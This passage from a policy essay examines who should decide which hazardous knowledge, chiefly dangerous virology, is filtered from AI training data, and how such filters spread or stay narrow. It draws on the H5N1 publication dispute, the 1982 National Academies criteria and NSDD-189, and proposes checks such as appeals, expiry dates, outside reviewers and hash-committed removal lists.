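China is weaker evidence for a slippery slope than it may seem. Its government controlled political speech long before chatbots, and Pan and Xu describe the AI rules as an extension of that censorship. Officials didn't start by removing information about virology and then move on to history. Ball and Hackemann are right that the methods for withholding bomb instructions can also withhold historical facts, and better methods make censorship easier. But the Chinese government already had a motive to censor and lists of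 keywords to block.

A control can spread in at least three ways, and each calls for a different defence. The British case is an example of *reuse of a tool*. An AI company with a working virology filter could likewise extend it to other subjects, and how easily depends on where the filter sits. Ball and Hackemann rate pretraining filters as expensive and fairly difficult to modify, and controls on a running model as cheap and easy. A company can add a subject to an output filter almost immediately but has to wait for the next model to change a pretraining filter, so output filters are likely to spread faster.

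A *vague definition* lets a control expand without new technology or a new rule. The Chinese standard's list of risks includes harming the national image and "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so the list grows whenever officials ban something else. The word "dogma" in the American order is similarly vague. *That Violates My Policies* (2025), a report from the free-expression research centre The Future of Free Speech, cites the centre's earlier finding that vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech. A company can reduce this problem by naming the specific techniques it removes instead of promising to remove "harmful" biology.

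A *change of decider* can give even a precisely worded control a new purpose. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and six months later he used federal purchasing against models that promoted diversity. A private owner can act even faster. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, and how its tone soon changed. Trusting a company to filter weapons knowledge therefore also means trusting whoever runs it later.

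### Controls that stayed narrow

People can easily overestimate how often controls spread to new subjects, because they remember the ones that did. The Internet Watch Foundation's own blocking list never expanded to cover copyright infringement or counterfeit goods, although internet providers used the same technology to block both. In 2010 Parliament passed separate powers to block pirate sites, but ministers never used them and Parliament later repealed them. Over several decades, the United States lifted nuclear secrecy from most of the civilian subjects it had covered.

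The software that blocks banknote copying is a particularly close comparison with AI filters. Central banks supply the makers of imaging software with secret code that recognises banknotes and stops people from copying them. Adobe confirmed in 2004 that Photoshop contained it. More than twenty years later, there is no public sign that anyone has extended the code to other kinds of image. That seems surprising, because the code sits inside a general-purpose tool and neither users nor most programmers can inspect it.

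Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes cycles in China's AI policy, with a crackdown from 2020 to 2022 followed by looser rules when the government wanted economic growth. The 2023 Measures date from this looser period, which may help explain why the final version exempted research. Even as the government relaxed its control of the industry, it still required public chatbots to censor political content.

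The narrow controls had at least one of two advantages. Some had a clear boundary, since a picture either shows a banknote or it doesn't. Others faced opponents who knew what they were losing and had the money to fight, such as the companies that wanted to build reactors or export encryption software. A filter for dangerous biology has neither advantage, because specialists disagree about where dangerous virology begins and users seldom notice the filter.

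## Who could decide, and what would check them

Users can hardly resist a filter they don't notice, so it matters a lot who decides and what rules they must follow. The main candidates are the developer, a security agency, an independent board of experts, a legislature backed by courts, and a process open to the public.

### The company or a security agency

Developers decide now because nobody has taken the decision away from them. Their best argument is that they hold the data and can test a filter before training begins. Their main failure is that outsiders usually can't see the decision and can never reverse it. Hardly anyone argues openly that a company should have the final say over what the public can learn from its models. Mark and Scher (2025) come fairly close in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American law would treat controls on AI. They suggest that regulators base safety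 tests on the risk frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves, because courts are more likely to accept rules modelled on industry standards. They admit that these frameworks are incomplete. A government that copied them would also give the companies' definitions of danger the force of law.

A security agency knows about threats nobody else can see, and it may be the only body able to compare a model's answer with a real secret. Sam Altman made roughly this argument when he said the government should decide how codebreaking research is done. But officials get into trouble for leaks and almost never for withholding harmless information, so they tend to restrict too much.

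Officials and advisers have said for decades that the government classifies too much. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, thought the government could cut classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 per cent. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that perhaps half of all classification was unnecessary. Both figures are informed guesses. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 111 classified documents from the office of the Secretary of Defense. It questioned the decision to classify 29 of them, about a quarter, and found at least one marking error in 92. The documents were not a random sample, so they can't show how common these problems are across the government. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*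 (2026) promises to roll back over-classification that keeps experts from contributing.

These estimates cover documents that mostly came from the government. An agency that decided what AI models may learn would be restricting other people's work, and would feel even less of the burden.

### Experts and the bird flu papers

Biologists have some experience of regulating their own research. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that join DNA from different organisms. Their agreement became the basis for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The best argument for a board of this kind is that its members understand the subject and have no commercial or intelligence-gathering interest in the decision. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National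 Security* (1982), a report on whether open research was helping the Soviet military, favoured a similar body inside the government, a single centre of scientific expertise that would weigh the advantages and disadvantages of openness when officials restricted research or proposed to.

In 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security specialists, whether journals should publish two papers on bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, and Fouchier had sent the paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had obtained a similar result with a hybrid of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic strain, and Kawaoka had sent his paper to *Nature*.

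In December the government announced the board's advice to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not order this. The journals' editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, such as those tracking the virus in Asia. Officials never produced a workable system, partly because of export rules and freedom-of-information law.

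The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Members had heard more about how the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air did not die. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they wanted. His complaint deserves some weight, because the NIH had helped pay for both studies and ran the board's office.

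The board had reason to change its advice after four months, since it had new information and the plan for sharing the full papers had failed. The split vote is more revealing, because all eighteen specialists had read the same paper and heard the same evidence. They probably disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, which expertise doesn't settle. The board also came to the papers very late, after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. By then it could do little except advise the journals whether to print the details.

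Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which the board didn't advise. Dutch officials told him that sending the paper to *Science* required an export licence under European rules on dual-use technology. He believed his work was exempt as basic scientific research, but he applied under protest and received the licence in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds without settling the main question, much as American courts had done with encryption.

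A board that reviewed training filters would have more time than this one had, because developers use the same filter for several models. But it would need real authority, and the current administration wants boards to have less. The White House strategy tells agencies to use advisory boards for recommendations and never to impose requirements, "even de facto". A company could then ignore a board's advice.

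### A law that courts can test

A legislature has the best claim to decide how much danger a society accepts, because voters can remove its members. Courts can then hold officials to the limits in the law. The main weakness is that this process is slow and easily leaves hard questions unanswered, as Congress did with questions about private nuclear inventors.

Mark and Scher consider two policies, one that would classify dangerous AI research and one that would require a company to get a government licence before releasing a powerful model. They call both sound but don't argue that either should be a priority. Each would need a new act of Congress, because under the *major questions doctrine* judges expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency before it takes control of something so important.

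Classifying research would be much harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat it as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to prove the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm that Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case. A prediction about what future AI might do would probably not meet that standard. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model, and note that there are no well-known reports of terrorists with nuclear weapons. But secrecy may explain little of that, because plutonium and enriched uranium are very hard to get.

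A licensing system could more easily survive a court challenge if it had four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. These safeguards are also a useful test for restrictions that never reach a judge. As far as the public knows, the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research had none of them.

If a law restricted what a model may tell people about a particular subject, a court might also apply *strict scrutiny*. The government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and that the law restricted neither much more speech nor much less than necessary to serve it. Mark and Scher think the government could show a compelling interest without proving that an attack was imminent. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful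 dispute resolution to groups the government had listed as terrorist.

The second half of the test would be harder. If the government required a filter that also deleted hepatitis studies and a report on a basketball tournament, a lawyer could use those mistakes as evidence that the rule was too broad. An exemption for open-weight models would also make the rule look too narrow. The companies' error rates would then matter in court, which would give the government a reason to collect them.

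Courts are a weak check when the party being restricted doesn't sue. A company that needs officials' goodwill may accept a bad order, just as *Scientific American* destroyed its copies in 1950. Mark and Scher point out that the First Amendment also protects listeners. A vaccine researcher might therefore be able to challenge a government order that removed knowledge from a model she uses, but only if she found out about the order.

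### A process open to the public

AI companies have tried asking the public. Meta has run citizens' assemblies, Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and OpenAI has paid for research on democratic ways to govern AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises shift much power away from the companies. The company chooses the questions, often after it has made the important decisions, and can ignore the answers.

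Voting has a further problem when the subject is virology. Cohen and Suzor observe that everyone may share an interest even when only a few people feel a particular threat to it. Nearly everyone wants good vaccines, but very few people would notice if a model had less information about cassava viruses or hepatitis B. A thousand randomly chosen citizens might reasonably vote for the strictest filter because none of them would expect to lose anything.

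Cohen and Suzor therefore argue for *contestability*, meaning that people outside a company can challenge its decisions and get a response. Nobody can define the public interest once and for all, so there has to be a way to correct the definition when it leaves someone out. This is the best argument for public involvement, and it doesn't require the public to set every threshold. Cohen and Suzor also accept that some decisions should be more open to challenge than others.

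They set out three conditions: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and some information must come from outside the company. Virologists could meet the first condition through their professional societies, but ordinary users who occasionally ask about health have no such group. To divide power, a developer could let one body define hazardous biology and another hear complaints about the definition. The third condition is the hardest to meet because almost everything known about commercial filters comes from the companies that built them.

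The main failure of a public process is that its participants can't safely see the most dangerous material. Citizens can discuss whether models should teach virology in general, but they can't compare two laboratory methods without learning both. They would have to trust someone else's description, and whoever writes it would have much influence over the result.

### Four criteria from 1982

The National Academies panel suggested a test for deciding *when* to restrict research, whoever makes the decision. It had found that universities were responsible for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union, and it preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

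1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of production.
3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

Government-funded work that would soon lead to military products might be classified. The panel also described a small grey area of research that met all four criteria but did not justify classification. For this research, the government could keep citizens of certain countries off a project and ask to see papers when researchers submitted them to a journal. Officials would have 60 days to request changes but could not insist on them.

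President Reagan's directive of September 1985, NSDD-189, adopted a simpler rule. The results of *fundamental research* were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and where national security required control, the government was to use classification (White House, 1985). Agencies had to consider whether to classify a project before funding it. This largely removed the panel's grey area, since officials would either classify the work or leave it unrestricted.

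The rule covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) excludes proprietary research and industrial development from its definition of fundamental research. It also allows restrictions under other statutes, such as export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon afterwards that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole.

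The principles of NSDD-189 still largely govern federal research policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), which notes that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found them still valid in 2024. Recent controls have mostly concerned who takes part in research and who pays for it. In January 2026 the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new steps against foreign influence and theft in projects the department funds. The August strategy calls for automated vetting of grant proposals but also praises an open research environment. An official who wanted a federally funded university group to stop publishing methods of attacking encryption would still have to take the directive into account. The directive does not protect a company's private research in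 this way.

### Applying the criteria to a training filter

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to filter harmful content out of their training data. Suppose Congress passed such a law, and an agency then wanted every American developer to delete the two bird flu papers and later studies that build on them. The panel's criteria would need one change, because the worry is now anyone who might start an outbreak, rather than the Soviet army.

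The papers probably meet the first criterion, since virology moves quickly and a skilled laboratory doesn't need years to apply a new method. They meet the second only in part. The methods sections describe how to produce something, but the lists of mutations are useful mainly for recognising dangerous strains in the wild. The agency would have a better case for deleting the methods than for deleting whole papers.

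The third criterion requires evidence about what a model adds to the papers themselves. A state weapons programme can read the papers itself and would gain little from a chatbot's explanation. A less skilled group might gain more, but the agency would have to show this by testing models trained with and without the papers.

The papers fail the fourth criterion because anyone can read them in the journals. The panel wanted all four criteria met, so the agency could not restrict the papers.

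The agency could fairly object that it wants to stop models from explaining the papers to people who couldn't otherwise follow them, not to hide the papers themselves. If so, the fourth criterion should apply to that kind of help. While a capable foreign or open-weight model still offers it, a rule for American developers deprives honest users of help and leaves a poisoner with an easy alternative. If no such model exists, the papers might pass the test for a time, and the agency would have to check again whenever a new model came out.

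By contrast, a newly discovered weakness in encryption that only one American company knows about could meet all four criteria until a Chinese laboratory finds it too.

According to the National Academies report, the panel confined its main conclusions to government-supported research because it thought security problems were most likely to arise there. That assumption is no longer safe now that private companies do the most advanced AI research. The criteria also don't oblige a company to keep the papers in its own product. They are more useful for judging an order that binds every company.

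### Seven checks

Whoever decides, other people need a way to find mistakes and get them corrected. For example, a hepatitis researcher might suspect that a model lacks much of the knowledge in her field because its developer filtered the training data.

The first requirement is a published definition of what the developer removes. The National Academies panel thought the government had a duty to define restricted subjects "in concrete terms", and it criticised an official list of critical military technologies for failing to do so. The list ran to about 700 pages and part of it was classified, so some of the exporters it was meant to guide weren't allowed to read it. A definition that named the virus families and the kinds of laboratory method would be much shorter and more useful.

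With written reasons, she would learn why hepatitis falls inside the definition, or that nobody had thought about it. The National Science Foundation likewise refused to accept objections from the NSA without an explanation. Reasons also let a later reviewer notice when circumstances have changed.

Once she had the reasons, she could *appeal*. American experience suggests that appeals are worthwhile. Since 1996, people whose requests to declassify a document have failed can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. In well over half of the documents it has decided, the panel has released at least some of what the agency wanted to keep secret. Officials who didn't make the original decision therefore often disagree with it, even though they work for the same government. This doesn't mean that most secrets are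 unjustified, since people presumably appeal when they think they have a strong case. The process can take years, however, and the panel has no authority over Restricted Data.

An appeal against a training filter would also need a realistic remedy. A developer won't retrain a large model to restore one hepatitis paper, but it could correct the filter before training the next model and, in the meantime, let the researcher search the excluded papers through a separate database.

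*Expiry dates* would make the developer reconsider a restriction that nobody had challenged. An agency can keep renewing a patent secrecy order, so an expiry date does little unless renewal requires new evidence. For AI, the natural date is the start of the next large training run. The 1982 panel's rules for shortening the military list, in the National Academies recommendations, are a good starting point. The panel wanted to drop anything that no longer offered a rival a significant near-term gain, the science behind slowly changing technologies, and components that aren't sensitive in themselves. The last rule would surely have removed "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics" from the EleutherAI team's blocklist.

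The panel also wanted the government to "record and tabulate" its restrictions on research. Similar public counts for a training filter would take little work. If a reviewer reads 400 randomly chosen documents that the filter removed, her estimate of the harmless share will usually be within about five percentage points of the truth. Separate estimates for 20 fields would take 8,000 documents, which a large company could manage. She couldn't use this method to measure how many hazardous documents the filter missed, because they are too rare. In the earlier example of a filter that left 25,000 hazardous documents among about 495 million, she would have to read nearly 20,000 to expect to find one.

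Counts should not identify individual scientists. In August 2026 the NIH proposed stronger local oversight of biohazard research, with new incident reports that would make researchers' names public. *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026), from AIP's science policy newsletter FYI, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expects objections because scientists who fear harassment might avoid reporting incidents.

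*Cleared outside reviewers* can examine what the public can't. The National Research Council's encryption committee showed the value of such review when it concluded that the public could debate the policy without the classified details. Few reviewers of a biology filter would need a government clearance, since most of the material is published and a confidentiality agreement with the company would be enough. Reviewers would need a clearance for nuclear or cryptographic secrets, and the government could withdraw it. They should therefore have a guaranteed right to publish their conclusions, even if they must leave out the evidence.

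The last check is *access for vetted researchers*, which reduces the harm of a restriction without lifting it. The bird flu case shows why this system should be in place before it is needed. Early in 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that biological data should have security levels, much as laboratories have safety levels. Most data would stay open. A small part, such as measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, would go only to users who had passed a check of their identity and purpose. BioTIER drew similar lines for the answers that models give. Hausenloy and colleagues would also require data sellers to verify which developers are buying certain datasets and report those developers to the government.

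Graded access works best for new data, because nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have copied. It also gives whoever vets applicants a good deal of power. Fouchier and Kawaoka worked with strains from Indonesia and Vietnam, where health officials had the most urgent use for the results. A small public laboratory in either country might find it harder to pass an American security check than a rich university. Applicants therefore need written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal.

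### Would a public list help attackers?

The usual objection to these checks is that attackers could use a list of dangerous knowledge to learn what to look for. This is a fair objection to publishing document titles or detailed keywords, especially for open-weight models such as Evo 2, whose users can add the missing material back.

The argument for keeping the restricted topics secret is much weaker if only the broad subjects are named. The US government publishes a list of the pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to handle, because the laboratories couldn't obey the rule otherwise. Anyone planning an attack can find the names of dangerous viruses in a textbook.

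A developer can keep the list of deleted documents secret from the public and still be held to account. It could give the full list to a few outside reviewers and publish a *hash* of it, the kind of short fingerprint that Daniel Bernstein used in his cipher. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but if the company later showed a court or regulator an altered list, that list wouldn't match the fingerprint. The company should make one fingerprint for the whole list, with some random text included, because a separate fingerprint for each paper would let an attacker test papers one by one to see which had been deleted.

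Authors could also ask the reviewers whether the filter had removed their work. The reviewers would have to check who was asking and limit the number of questions, or an attacker could slowly reconstruct the list of removed work. Honest authors would find these checks a nuisance, but they would still learn more than any major developer tells them now.

### The auditors due at the end of December

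Outside auditors may soon get some access to the large developers. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the standards require.

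The auditors could examine removal decisions if the standards or their contracts include them, but there is no public sign yet that they will. An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. An auditor could confirm that a named person approved the filter's threshold, that the company tested for over-removal, and that the filter deletes what the policy describes. This would be an improvement, because nobody outside the companies can confirm any of it today.

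An audit would still not assess whether the policy was sound. If a company's rules treated all of virology as hazardous, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter worked as intended. The auditor would also need government permission to see classified nuclear indicators or restricted findings about encryption. And because the company hires the auditor, the contract may determine who can read the report. An auditor who told the company that its filter had deleted most of the research on hepatitis B might have no right to tell anyone who studies the disease.
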